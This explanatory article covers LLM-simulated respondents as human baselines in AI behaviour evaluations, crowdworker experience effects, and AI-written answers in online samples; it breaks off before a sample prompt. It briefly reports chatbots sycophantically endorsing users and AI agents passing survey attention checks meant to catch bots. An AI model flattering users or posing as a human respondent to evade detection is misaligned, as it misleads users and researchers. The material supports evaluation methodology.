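# Using LLM-simulated respondents as human baselines in evaluations of AI behaviour

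## What a human baseline measures in an evaluation of AI behaviour

A human baseline is the human result on a task, which an evaluator compares with an AI system's result. Researchers need one to claim that a large language model (LLM) conforms, takes risks or trusts strangers more or less than people do. They usually recruit people through online platforms that pay for short tasks, and many workers on those platforms have already seen the standard psychology experiments. A cheaper substitute that has attracted attention in recent years is to give a language model a description of a person and have it answer the questions as that person. The resulting set of answers is called a simulated respondent. Such a study can involve two language models: the tested model, whose behaviour the evaluator wants to measure, and the simulating model, which produces the stand-in human answers.

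### Tests of skill and tests of behaviour

Evaluators distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes these as what a system can do and what it will tend to do. A mathematics exam measures capability, while a test of whether a system drops a correct answer because seven others gave a wrong one measures conformity, which is a propensity.

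In a skill test, the human result is a score to beat. Burnell and colleagues propose placing each system on the distribution of human scores and reporting the percentage of people it outperforms. Higher scores are uncontroversially better, so a system at the 99th percentile does better than one at the median.

Behaviour has no such direction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast into mathematics. Item response theory, a standard statistical framework for testing, gives the probability of success on a test item as

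P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ)).

Success is now likely only inside an "ideal band" between the two limits. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both earn less on average than they would from the 50% chance.

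The task's payoffs determine that ideal band, and people may well fall outside it. A human baseline measures the level and spread of behaviour in a particular population. It is not a target for the tested model. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, call their human comparison a diagnostic tool and do not argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population's opinions.

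Their study also shows why the spread matters. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action, asked 10 people about each, and sampled 20 answers per dilemma from each of 25 models. For every dilemma they calculated the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that favoured, say, the empathetic action. Where people split about evenly, a typical model's answers still agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and for many models the difference came close to 50 points, the largest value possible at an even split. Averaging the answers over all dilemmas could hide this difference completely. A model that always picks the empathetic action in half the dilemmas and never in the other half has an average of 50%, the same as a population that splits evenly on every dilemma.

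The spread of answers in a human sample comes from different people holding different views, whereas the spread in a model's answers comes from chance in how one system generates text. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, put a single question to a model many times and compare the distribution of answers before and after the model sees a manufactured consensus. This is a sound way to measure how far the consensus shifts the model's answers, but those answers still come from one system and are not a sample of a population.

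### What a usable baseline needs

*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a checklist drawn from measurement theory to review 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. Its lay summary concludes that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy. Many studies recruited too few people, and many in effect gave people and machines different tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-authored, also lists convenience samples and missing statements of uncertainty among the review's complaints. The review concerns performance, where a poor baseline sometimes does little harm, because a system that scores far above everyone in the sample probably scores above most people outside it too. A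 poor baseline is more of a problem in a behavioural test, because a gap in either direction counts as a finding.

A usable human baseline needs a named population. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots explicitly endorse what a user has done. For general advice questions, the researchers took the human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists. Those answers endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the paper notes that they probably reflect prevailing American norms. For a moral-judgement test, the researchers chose 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had voted the poster to be in the wrong. The human endorsement rate there is 0% by construction, because the community verdict leaves out any readers who sided with the poster. The models' average was 51%. Both human figures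 are reasonable baselines for their sources, but neither measures how often a randomly chosen adult would endorse the user.

For skill tests, Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For behavioural tests, researchers should also specify whether respondents have already encountered the paradigm (the standard set-up reused from study to study) or its materials. Those who have are called experienced participants, and the rest are first-time participants.

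People and models also need the same items under the same conditions, which for Burnell and colleagues include the instructions, the response format and access to tools. Conformity research shows why. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one participant among seven to nine actors and asked the group to judge the length of a line. On the critical trials, when the actors announced an obviously wrong answer, participants went along about 32% of the time. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models a text version of the line task and eight sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, each with seven wrong answers from supposed peers, and found an average conformity rate of 13.3%. That is less than half the rate Asch found in people, but the difference may partly reflect the conditions. The models read text while Asch's participants sat in a room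 with other people, and the models' questions included science while Asch's participants judged lines they could plainly see.

The human conformity rate depends heavily on the experiment's set-up, so it can only be stated for a specified experiment. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which human conformity rose to 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group. In Asch's work, conformity fell to about 5.5% when a single ally gave the correct answer. The models' rate also depended on the set-up, halving to 6.7% when they were instructed to reason before answering.

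The precision of a human baseline also depends on the number of respondents. If n people each answer once and a share p of them conforms, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. A measured rate of 37% has a margin of error of about ±9.5 percentage points with 100 people and ±3 with 1,000. With 10 people and an even split, as in a single dilemma from Taubenfeld and colleagues, the margin is about ±31 points, so they have to draw their conclusions from averages over many dilemmas.

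The n in that formula is the number of people. Fifty answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of fifty people, because one person's answers resemble each other. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can predict how individuals reason, resamples its 54 participants at random 1,000 times and recomputes every result. The paper notes that variation between runs of a model does not cover the uncertainty from who happened to take part. The gap between models and people remained on one of its two tasks. On the other, the intervals overlapped, and the paper claims no difference.

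Stated uncertainty matters just as much for a claim that a model behaves like people. A small sample will often fail to show a difference, which is easy to mistake for similarity. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses equivalence tests, in which the researcher decides how small a difference must be to count as negligible and the data must then show that the difference is that small. In a game where players repeatedly pay into a common pool, eight of eleven models passed this test on their first-round contributions, but none matched the human contributions at the end of the game. A baseline of first-round contributions alone would not have shown the later mismatch.

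Reporting standards now call for much of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It recommends that developers describe the human sample, how they recruited it, how they elicited the human performance, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

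### Where baselines come from

Evaluators can recruit new people, reuse published human results or simulate respondents.

Recruiting new participants gives the most control, since the researcher can show them exactly the items the model will see. It also costs the most. Taubenfeld and colleagues needed more than 22,000 choices to get only 10 per dilemma.

Published human results are free to use and sometimes draw on decades of experiments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models with pooled human results, including a cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. In the trust game, where one player sends money that the experimenter triples and the other decides how much to give back, people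 send about half and return about 37% of the tripled sum. An evaluator who uses such figures also accepts the original participants, instructions and stakes. The figures can also contain mistakes. Bin Tareaf found that two values in one of his human reference distributions had been mis-transcribed, and recomputed the comparisons from the published table. He also labels one of his reference results as coming from a single experiment, whereas most of the others summarise many.

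Simulated respondents are the newest source of human baselines. *Validating language models as study participants* (Jessica Hullman, 2025) describes how researchers prompt an LLM with the instructions of a survey or experiment and a participant persona, such as a demographic description, to avoid the cost of recruiting real people. Simulated respondents can answer exactly the same items as the tested model, while published human results rarely cover those items. Whether the simulated answers describe any human population is still an open question.

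*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of LLMs in behavioural experiments. Some researchers use them to model people, and then have to show that the answers correspond to human ones. Others study the AI's own behaviour, and for them a departure from human findings is as informative as a match. An evaluation with a simulated baseline does both. The tested model's answers are evidence about that model whatever they turn out to be, but the baseline is a claim about people, so it needs evidence that its answers correspond to human ones, even though the study is about AI.

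### Stable is not the same as valid

A baseline is stable if repeated measurements give the same number, and valid if that number is right for the population it is supposed to describe. Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction. The sources of uncertainty they list for an evaluation include random variation between runs and whether the test captures what it is meant to measure.

Language models can be so consistent that their repeatability is easily mistaken for accuracy. The models in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues gave the same answer more than 90% of the time on dilemmas that divided people about evenly. They were acting as advisers, not as simulated people, but a simulating model with the same consistency would produce a very repeatable baseline with the wrong spread. Adding more simulated respondents would not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not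 systematic error.

### How baseline error enters the result

The basic calculation in a behavioural comparison is a subtraction:

measured gap = tested model's rate − baseline rate.

Suppose the baseline misses the true human rate by some error, so that baseline rate = true human rate + error. Then

measured gap = (tested model's rate − true human rate) − error.

The gap is the tested model's score minus the human baseline, so any error in the baseline shifts the gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the baseline is 10 points too low, the model looks 10 points more conformist compared with humans than it is.

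In an invented example, a tested model gives in to a wrong majority in 30% of trials. First-time participants do so in 37%, an experienced crowd in 25% and simulated respondents in 5%. The evaluator wants to compare the model with people who are new to the task, so 37% counts as the true human rate.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Rate | Error | Measured gap | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
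| First-time participants | 37% | 0 | −7 points | The model conforms less than people |
| Experienced participants | 25% | −12 points | +5 points | The model conforms slightly more |
| Simulated respondents | 5% | −32 points | +25 points | The model conforms far more |

The tested model behaved the same way in every row, so the conclusion depended on the choice of baseline. The simulated baseline would also look the most precise. With 10,000 simulated respondents, its margin of error would be about ±0.4 points, although its estimate is 32 points off. The correct baseline, with 100 first-time participants who each answer once, would have a margin of ±9.5 points, which is too wide to show whether a gap of −7 points is real. With 400 participants, the margin would fall to about ±4.7 points.

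The figures are invented because no published evaluation appears to have compared first-time participants, experienced participants and simulated respondents on one task with one tested model.

A study can tolerate more baseline error when the true gap is larger. If the tested model had conformed in 80% of trials, the three gaps would be +43, +55 and +75 points. All three baselines would then support the claim that the model conforms more than people do, although the estimates of how much more would differ by up to 32 points.

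A claim about which of two models is more human-like needs a human baseline. Comparing the models only with each other doesn't, because subtracting the same baseline from both rates doesn't change the difference between them. If a second model conforms in 10% of trials, the first model, at 30%, is closer to the first-time participants' 37%, but the second is closer to the simulated respondents' 5%.

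## How repeat participants and AI-written answers distort crowdsourced samples

In the invented conformity example, first-time participants gave in to the majority in 37% of trials, while an online crowd did so in 25%. A real crowd can differ from first-time participants because some of its members have done the experiment before and some let a chatbot write their answers.

### How a shared panel produces experienced participants

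Most crowdsourced studies recruit from a panel, a standing list of people who have signed up to do short tasks for pay. For years the most popular panel among academics was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005. Panel members can stay for years and take part in studies by any number of laboratories, whereas students leave a university's participant pool when they graduate.

The MTurk panel is also smaller than Amazon's advertised figure of more than 500,000 registered workers suggests. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, counted only 80,000 to 85,000 active US workers a year in the records of TurkPrime, whose software researchers use to run MTurk studies. The true figure is somewhat higher, because some workers never took a task through TurkPrime. They also cite an earlier estimate that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300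 workers in any three months.

In the TurkPrime records, the most active 5.7% of these workers completed 42.2% of all tasks, so fewer than 5,000 people filled close to half of the places in each year's studies. The 72.4% of workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks accounted for only 12.3% of the work.

An early count of academic studies alone found a similar imbalance. Across 132 studies from several research groups, 7,498 workers completed 16,408 tasks. The busiest 1% of workers did 11% of the tasks, and the busiest 10% did 41%. In a follow-up survey of 300 workers, about a third followed particular academic researchers and watched for their new studies, so people who took part in a laboratory's last experiment are among the most likely to join its next one. Online discussion of studies seemed a smaller problem, since only about 13% of workers had ever seen a discussion of what a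 social science study contained.

Researchers make the imbalance worse with their entry rules. Most admit only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating, which shuts out roughly 35% of the pool. Robinson and colleagues consider such rules the main cause of the problem, but their data suggest that dropping them changes little. When they opened a study to everyone, 97% of the people who joined had completed more than 100 tasks and 63% had completed at least 5,000, because very active workers get to new tasks first.

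Laboratories often reuse the same tasks. In *Online panels in social science research*, Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) recruited 474 MTurk workers and 782 members of Prime Panels, a service that draws on market-research panels. After each task, they asked participants whether they had seen it before. Among the MTurk workers who passed a short test of English and attention, 79% said they had already taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three trick questions, and 61% knew the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Only 25% knew a standard problem about choosing a response to a disease outbreak, and 6% knew a task about the height of Mount Everest. On Prime Panels, the figures were 19%, 11%, 7% and 7%. The share of experienced participants in a single crowd can therefore vary widely from task to task.

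### How experience changes answers

Most obviously, participants who have worked out or looked up a correct answer in one study can give it again in another. They may also remember the explanation that researchers often provide at the end of a study and use it to guess what the next one is about. Boredom can make them think less about a familiar task.

Repeat participants may also remember a different version of the question from an earlier study. In many experiments, each person sees only one version, and the effect is the difference between the groups' answers. In the Everest task, researchers ask some people whether the mountain is higher or lower than 2,000 feet and others whether it is higher or lower than 45,000 feet. Everyone then estimates its height, and people who saw the larger number tend to give larger estimates. Someone who answered the 2,000-foot version last month may remember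 their estimate when they see the 45,000-foot version. This pulls the new answer down and narrows the difference between the groups.

Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) tested the effects of repeat participation in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*. Their participants completed the same 12 tasks twice, first for a large replication project called Many Labs and again a few days, a week or a month later. Effect sizes, which measure on a standard scale how much a manipulation changes answers, were markedly lower the second time. They fell most when people switched conditions, as would be expected if people remembered the first condition. Because the same people answered both times, differences between kinds of people are unlikely to explain the drop.

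Practice can raise scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its best-known question says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, though 10 cents is the answer that comes to mind first. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) examined the test in three studies with 3,660 participants. On MTurk, 43.5% of workers gave the correct answer, compared with 11.7% of people on a commercial panel run by the survey company Qualtrics.

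The two panels may attract different kinds of people, so that comparison alone does not prove that workers remembered the answer. Woike's altered versions of the question provide better evidence. One group had to give the price of the bat, which is $1.05. Only 21% answered correctly, while 57% gave one of the two usual answers for the ball. Another version made the problem trivial by stating that the bat costs $1.00, so 10 cents became correct. Yet 13% answered 5 cents, and these workers had completed far more tasks than those who answered correctly. Both errors make sense if people recognised the question and recalled an answer without reading closely.

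Some workers had learned the method as well as the answer. When Woike changed the prices and changed the objects to a golden bat and ball, 37% still answered correctly. In his second study, 700 workers averaged 1.93 correct answers out of three on the original test and 1.60 on a version with new numbers.

Woike reports other researchers' evidence in defence of the test. In a re-analysis of more than 3,000 people who took it repeatedly, first and last scores correlated at 0.81 and both predicted related measures, so the test still ranks people well. But for a human baseline, the average matters as much as the ranking, and repetition raises the average. In the same re-analysis, 26% of people improved and only 10% got worse.

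The trolley dilemma has no correct answer to memorise, which makes it more like a test of behaviour. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, but far fewer would push a bystander in front of it to stop it. In the 2019 comparison by Chandler and colleagues, 78.2% of MTurk workers accepted the diversion and 30.5% accepted the push, a difference of 47.7 percentage points. On Prime Panels the difference was 57.9 points. Among the 173 MTurk workers who had never seen the dilemma, it was 51.1 points, which no longer differed significantly from the Prime Panels result. With so few people, though, the researchers could have missed a remaining gap.

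Robinson and colleagues compared MTurk workers who met the usual entry rules with newcomers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. Their first experiment had about 250 people in each group.

| Task | Had seen it before (standard / newcomers) | Result, standard workers | Result, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 75% / 28% | 2.01 correct of 3 | 1.28 correct of 3 |
| Trolley dilemma | 64% / 14% | 48-point difference | 74-point difference |
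| Disease problem | 32% / 2% | 29-point difference | 31-point difference |
| Height of Everest | 6% / 3% | effect size 1.36 | effect size 1.30 |

The results differed most on the two tasks that standard workers knew best. A second experiment, with about 150 people per group, again found much higher test scores among standard workers. The trolley effect was again larger among newcomers (61 points versus 48), but this time the difference was not statistically significant. The distortion was in the same direction across the experiments, but its size remains uncertain.

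Comparing only the size of an effect can miss differences between standard workers and newcomers, as the disease problem shows. Participants choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 people and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. People prefer the certain option when the wording emphasises lives saved, and the gamble when it emphasises deaths. Changing the wording shifted both groups' choices by about 30 points, so experience seems not to affect the size of the shift. But standard workers chose the certain option more often than newcomers under both the lives-saved wording (77% against 61%) and the deaths wording (48% against 30%). The second experiment found similar gaps.

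Familiarity with the problem probably does not explain this. In the 2019 comparison, MTurk workers who had never seen the problem chose the certain option almost exactly as often as MTurk workers in general, while Prime Panels participants chose it less often. Long-standing MTurk workers may be more cautious on this question than new workers or people on other panels. An evaluator could use either group to measure how strongly wording affects choices. But the two groups would give baselines for how often people take the gamble that differ by more than 16 points, and excluding people who knew the problem would not remove the difference.

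### When experience makes little difference

Some effects hold up well when people repeat an experiment. In nine preregistered experiments on MTurk, three each on perception and action, memory, and language, researchers tested the same people twice, three or four days apart. In each experiment, 80 participants saw identical materials the second time and 80 saw new ones. All nine effects appeared both times and were, if anything, slightly larger the second time, whether or not the materials had changed.

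Repeating these tasks did not change the result, because each participant had gone through every condition the first time and the purpose was hard to guess. People did learn something, since they often responded faster the second time. Some of them may have met similar tasks before the first session, in which case the study compared experienced participants with slightly more experienced ones.

Research on cooperation shows that a crowd's results can change for reasons other than participants' experience. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. In their game, four players each choose how much money to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute. Participants who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than those who had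 to wait at least that long. In a related experiment, the researchers used a writing exercise to encourage either intuition or careful reasoning. Encouraging intuition raised contributions only among people who had never taken part in such a study.

The effect of time pressure later faded on MTurk. By 2013, workers reported that they had played a median of 10 such games, and Rand and colleagues suggested that this experience had weakened the effect. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) failed to find the effect in four experiments with ordinary MTurk workers, then ran a fifth only with people new to the game. If experience were the explanation, the effect should have returned, but contributions averaged 19.4 cents out of 40 under time pressure and 21.7 cents after a delay, the opposite of the predicted pattern.

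After exclusions, 74 people remained in that fifth experiment, so the difference has a margin of error of about ±7 cents. The result counts against the experience hypothesis but does not rule out a modest effect among newcomers. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also point to another group's three failed attempts to reproduce the original finding with participants who were presumably new to the game. The finding may have been fragile from the start, in which case an evaluator who used it as a baseline could not fix the problem by changing panels.

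### Which tasks are vulnerable, and by how much

Experience distorts results most when participants can reuse what they learned in earlier studies, such as a correct answer, the study's purpose or what happened in the other condition. It has little effect on speeded tasks in which every participant sees all conditions. The distortion also depends on how many participants have already seen the task. The Everest task should be vulnerable, because participants can remember an earlier estimate, but it has been safe in practice because few workers had seen it before.

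An Asch-style conformity test looks vulnerable to repeat participants because it depends on people believing that the other answers are real, and someone who has had the deception explained may not believe it a second time. None of the experiments above tested this, so it is unclear even whether repeat participants would conform more or less. Some might ignore a majority they suspect is fake, while others might go along with it because they think the researcher wants them to.

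A crowd's result is an average over its experienced and first-time members. If p is the share of participants who have met the paradigm before, then

observed rate = (1 − p) × first-time rate + p × experienced rate.

In the invented example, suppose 60% of the crowd has experience of the conformity test, and that first-time participants conform in 37% of trials and experienced ones in 17%. The crowd's rate is then 0.4 × 37% + 0.6 × 17% = 25%. Subtracting the first-time rate from both sides gives the error in the baseline:

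error = p × (experienced rate − first-time rate).

Here the error is 0.6 × (−20) = −12 points. It would be smaller if fewer people knew the paradigm or if experience changed their answers less. An evaluator needs both quantities to estimate the error.

The real trolley data allow a rough estimate of the error. About 61% of the MTurk workers had seen the dilemma before. The whole group accepted the diversion 78.2% of the time, and first-time participants accepted it 85.5% of the time. If experienced workers were spread evenly over the two versions, they accepted it about 74% of the time, and a baseline from the whole group would be 7 points lower than the rate for first-time participants. For the push, the same calculation gives an error of about 4 points. These errors are large enough to matter when a tested model differs from people by 5 or 10 points.

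The formula simplifies by treating experience as something a person either has or lacks. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester object to this simplification in the cooperation research, where a single earlier game was enough to make someone "experienced". Someone who played once two years ago may behave quite differently from someone who played 10 times last month.

### AI-written answers in human samples

An AI-written answer puts something close to a simulated respondent into a sample that is supposed to be human. An AI agent, a program that operates a computer on its own, can complete a whole survey with no person involved. More commonly, a participant asks a chatbot for help with some answers.

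In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI agent on standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless participants. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials, so passing these checks no longer proves that a respondent is human. The experiment did not measure how many agents are taking real surveys.

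AI agents that complete surveys so far appear to be rare outside MTurk. The 2026 preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and detected agents or bots in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% of responses from each other platform. Most of the detected responses resembled older scripted bots more than language models.

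The study came from the research team at Prolific, a company that runs a panel of research participants and has an obvious interest in the result. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes the study in an open letter. He adds that when the team sent real language-model agents through the survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure of data quality. Ordinary quality checks would therefore have missed such agents, so the low count depends on a separate automated test, which had worked perfectly in a pilot. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper that used Prolific for its own survey, cites a second study with a similar result. In that study, Çelebi, Exley and colleagues compared human respondents with 240 agent runs and found virtually no Prolific respondents with the network signatures typical of agents.

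Estimates of how often real participants use chatbots vary much more widely. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), crowdworkers summarised texts, and a trained classifier attributed about a third of the summaries to AI. In a 2024 survey on Prolific that Westwood cites, 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evidently AI-written answers in up to 45% of submissions to some of the researchers' own studies.

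*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) uses keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. In a separate series of surveys with 250 people, under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk were AI-assisted, depending on the conditions.

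Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly to records of the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.00% of submissions (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and the rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

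These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. In this study, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. A survey that asks whether people have ever used AI will therefore produce a far higher figure than a count of affected submissions. The type of task also matters. An estimate based on summarising text reflects a task that is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, whereas the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds.

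The 1% figure could be biased in either direction. Most of the workers also used other AI services, which Sehgal and colleagues could not observe, so the true rate may be higher. But the researchers had selected frequent ChatGPT users, who probably rely on AI more than the average worker does, and they leave open which bias is larger. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a registered trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants and comparison samples from other platforms. The trial is due to run until the end of 2026.

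Even multiple-choice questions are affected, as 53% of the AI-assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Subjective questions, such as those about a person's attitudes or preferences, are what a behavioural baseline is supposed to measure, and 55% of the AI-assisted submissions included help with them.

The mixture formula applies here too, with q as the share of answers that a chatbot wrote:

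observed rate = (1 − q) × human rate + q × chatbot rate.

Suppose people conform in 37% of trials and chatbots in 5%, like the simulated respondents in the invented example. If chatbots write 1% of the answers, the observed rate is 36.7%, a negligible error. If they write 9%, the observed rate is 34.1%, and if they write a third, it falls to about 26%.

This contamination has a particular consequence in evaluations of AI. If the chatbot behaves just like the tested model, then every copied answer moves the human baseline towards that model. Putting the tested model's rate in place of the chatbot rate gives

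measured gap = (1 − q) × (tested model's rate − human rate).

A model looks more human-like than it is when some answers in the human sample are AI-written. Simulated respondents can also look more accurate than they are when researchers check them against such a sample. If 1% of the answers are AI-written, this hardly matters, but if one third are, a true gap of 30 points would shrink to 20.

In experiments, undetected AI use can make effects look smaller or larger, depending on the task. The keystroke researchers simulated a 9% rate of undetected AI use and found that it could reduce effect sizes by 10% and increase the required sample by up to 30%. Sehgal and colleagues cite another simulation in which a 4.4% rate of AI use made an effect look 2.3 points larger. AI use could also make a population look more uniform than it is, since research cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses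 in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI-generated responses to open-ended questions are systematically more alike than human ones.

### Remedies and their limits

MTurk gives each worker a permanent identifier, which a laboratory can use to block people from a second study with the same paradigm. In the platform's early years, only 5 of 132 published papers reported dealing with repeat participants. Blocking also covers only the studies a laboratory knows about, so unless laboratories share their lists, someone who has already seen the trolley dilemma in another laboratory's study will still count as new.

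Asking participants about earlier studies can reveal experience from any laboratory, but people forget, and some answer carelessly. In the 2019 comparison, 22% of the Prime Panels members who failed the screening test claimed to have seen the Everest task, against about 6% of everyone else. Chandler and colleagues attribute the excess to careless answers. The question should come after the task, so it does not hint at what is being studied, and payment should not depend on the answer. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester told participants they would be paid either way, and some then admitted to experience that should have excluded them.

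Researchers can recruit newcomers on MTurk fairly easily. More than half of the US workers active in a given year were new to the platform, and about 4,700 joined each month. In Robinson and colleagues' first experiment, newcomers passed the attention checks about as often as standard workers, and data collection took the same time. In the second, 79% of newcomers passed all four checks, compared with 91% of standard workers. The researchers suggest either limiting how many tasks participants can have completed or setting a quota, such as reserving 70% of places for people with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks.

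However, a low task count does not guarantee that a participant is new to a test. Between 20% and 28% of the newcomers had already seen the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the first experiment, 54% of newcomers were Christian and 31% were Democrats, compared with 38% and 48% of standard workers. These differences may or may not bring the sample closer to the evaluator's target population. The experiments also predate the spread of chatbots, and the high rate of bots on MTurk in 2026 makes it risky to assume that its newcomers are still as reliable.

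Recruiting people who are new to a platform could reduce the number who already know the experiment but increase the number of chatbot answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, in research by Janet Xu and colleagues, people newer to Prolific were more likely to say they had used AI writing assistance. This trade-off is worth checking for but is not established. Xu's finding relies on self-reported use at one point in time, and Sehgal and colleagues found no link between AI assistance and how many submissions a worker makes per day.

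New materials help when participants have memorised the answers. In an early experiment with 100 MTurk workers, those who had completed more tasks scored higher on the original Cognitive Reflection Test, but not on new questions with the same structure. The changes have to be obvious, since Woike's subtle alterations made the problem worse when experienced workers mistook the new question for the old one. New wording also helps less when participants can recognise the whole set-up. Changing the lines in a conformity test, for example, would not hide the row of people who all give the same wrong answer. Results from new materials also can't be compared directly with older published results, so the evaluator has to collect human answers to the same version that the tested model receives.

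Switching to a less experienced panel reduces participants' prior exposure to study materials, but it can also change results for reasons unrelated to experience. Prime Panels members had seen the trolley dilemma far less often than MTurk workers, but 32% of them failed the screening test, compared with 6% on MTurk. They were also older and more religious, which affected at least one result. When participants first considered God's view of abortion, Prime Panels members became more opposed to abortion themselves, while MTurk workers, far fewer of whom believed in God, did not change significantly.

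Current safeguards against AI-written answers are weak. Prolific's optional detector examines only open-ended questions, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved questions with fixed answers. Telling participants not to use AI does little on its own, because they are rarely penalised for ignoring the instruction. In all 60 submissions where Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the study prohibited AI and that the researcher had made a payment decision, the participant was paid. Technical measures, such as disabling copy and paste, reduced AI use in the surveys with 250 people but did not necessarily improve data quality.

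Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers over many studies instead of judging each answer separately. In their sample, the 21 heaviest AI users, about 5% of the workers, produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Excluding them would lower the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. Platforms would have to do this vetting, because a single laboratory sees too little of each worker to identify heavy users.

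An evaluator who cannot recruit only first-time participants can still record which participants have seen the experimental paradigm before and report the two groups separately, but each group's estimate will be less precise. If 60% of a sample of 400 have seen it before, only 160 first-time participants remain, and the margin of error around a conformity rate of 37% grows from ±4.7 to ±7.5 percentage points. The evaluator would need to recruit about 1,000 people in total from the same pool to get back to ±4.7 points.

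## How simulated respondents are produced

Some crowdworkers submit a chatbot's answers as their own. Researchers who simulate respondents generate such answers on purpose.

Two research groups developed the method independently, and both papers appeared in journals or conference proceedings in 2023. In *Out of One, Many*, first released as a preprint, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) studied political opinion. They turned the demographic details of real US survey participants into short first-person descriptions and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue the text. Each participant had one simulated counterpart, and the researchers called the simulated group a silicon sample.

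Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, used language models to simulate people taking part in experiments. One was the ultimatum game, in which a player proposes how to split $10 and a second player either accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Another was Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders participants to give someone electric shocks. Aher and colleagues suspect that experiments are harder to simulate than political surveys, because internet text contains strong links between demographic groups and political views, but people's actions sometimes contradict what they say.

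### The procedure

Most simulations follow the same steps:

1. Choose the target population, such as adults in the United States.
2. Draw personas from it, so that age, education and other traits are about as common as in the population.
3. Write a persona prompt for each one, which describes the person that the simulating model should answer as.
4. Add the test item, in the version for one experimental condition.
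5. Run the model and record its answer.
6. Repeat for the remaining personas and conditions.
7. Combine the answers into an average or a response distribution, meaning the share of respondents who give each possible answer.

For a conformity test, the full prompt for one simulated respondent could read:

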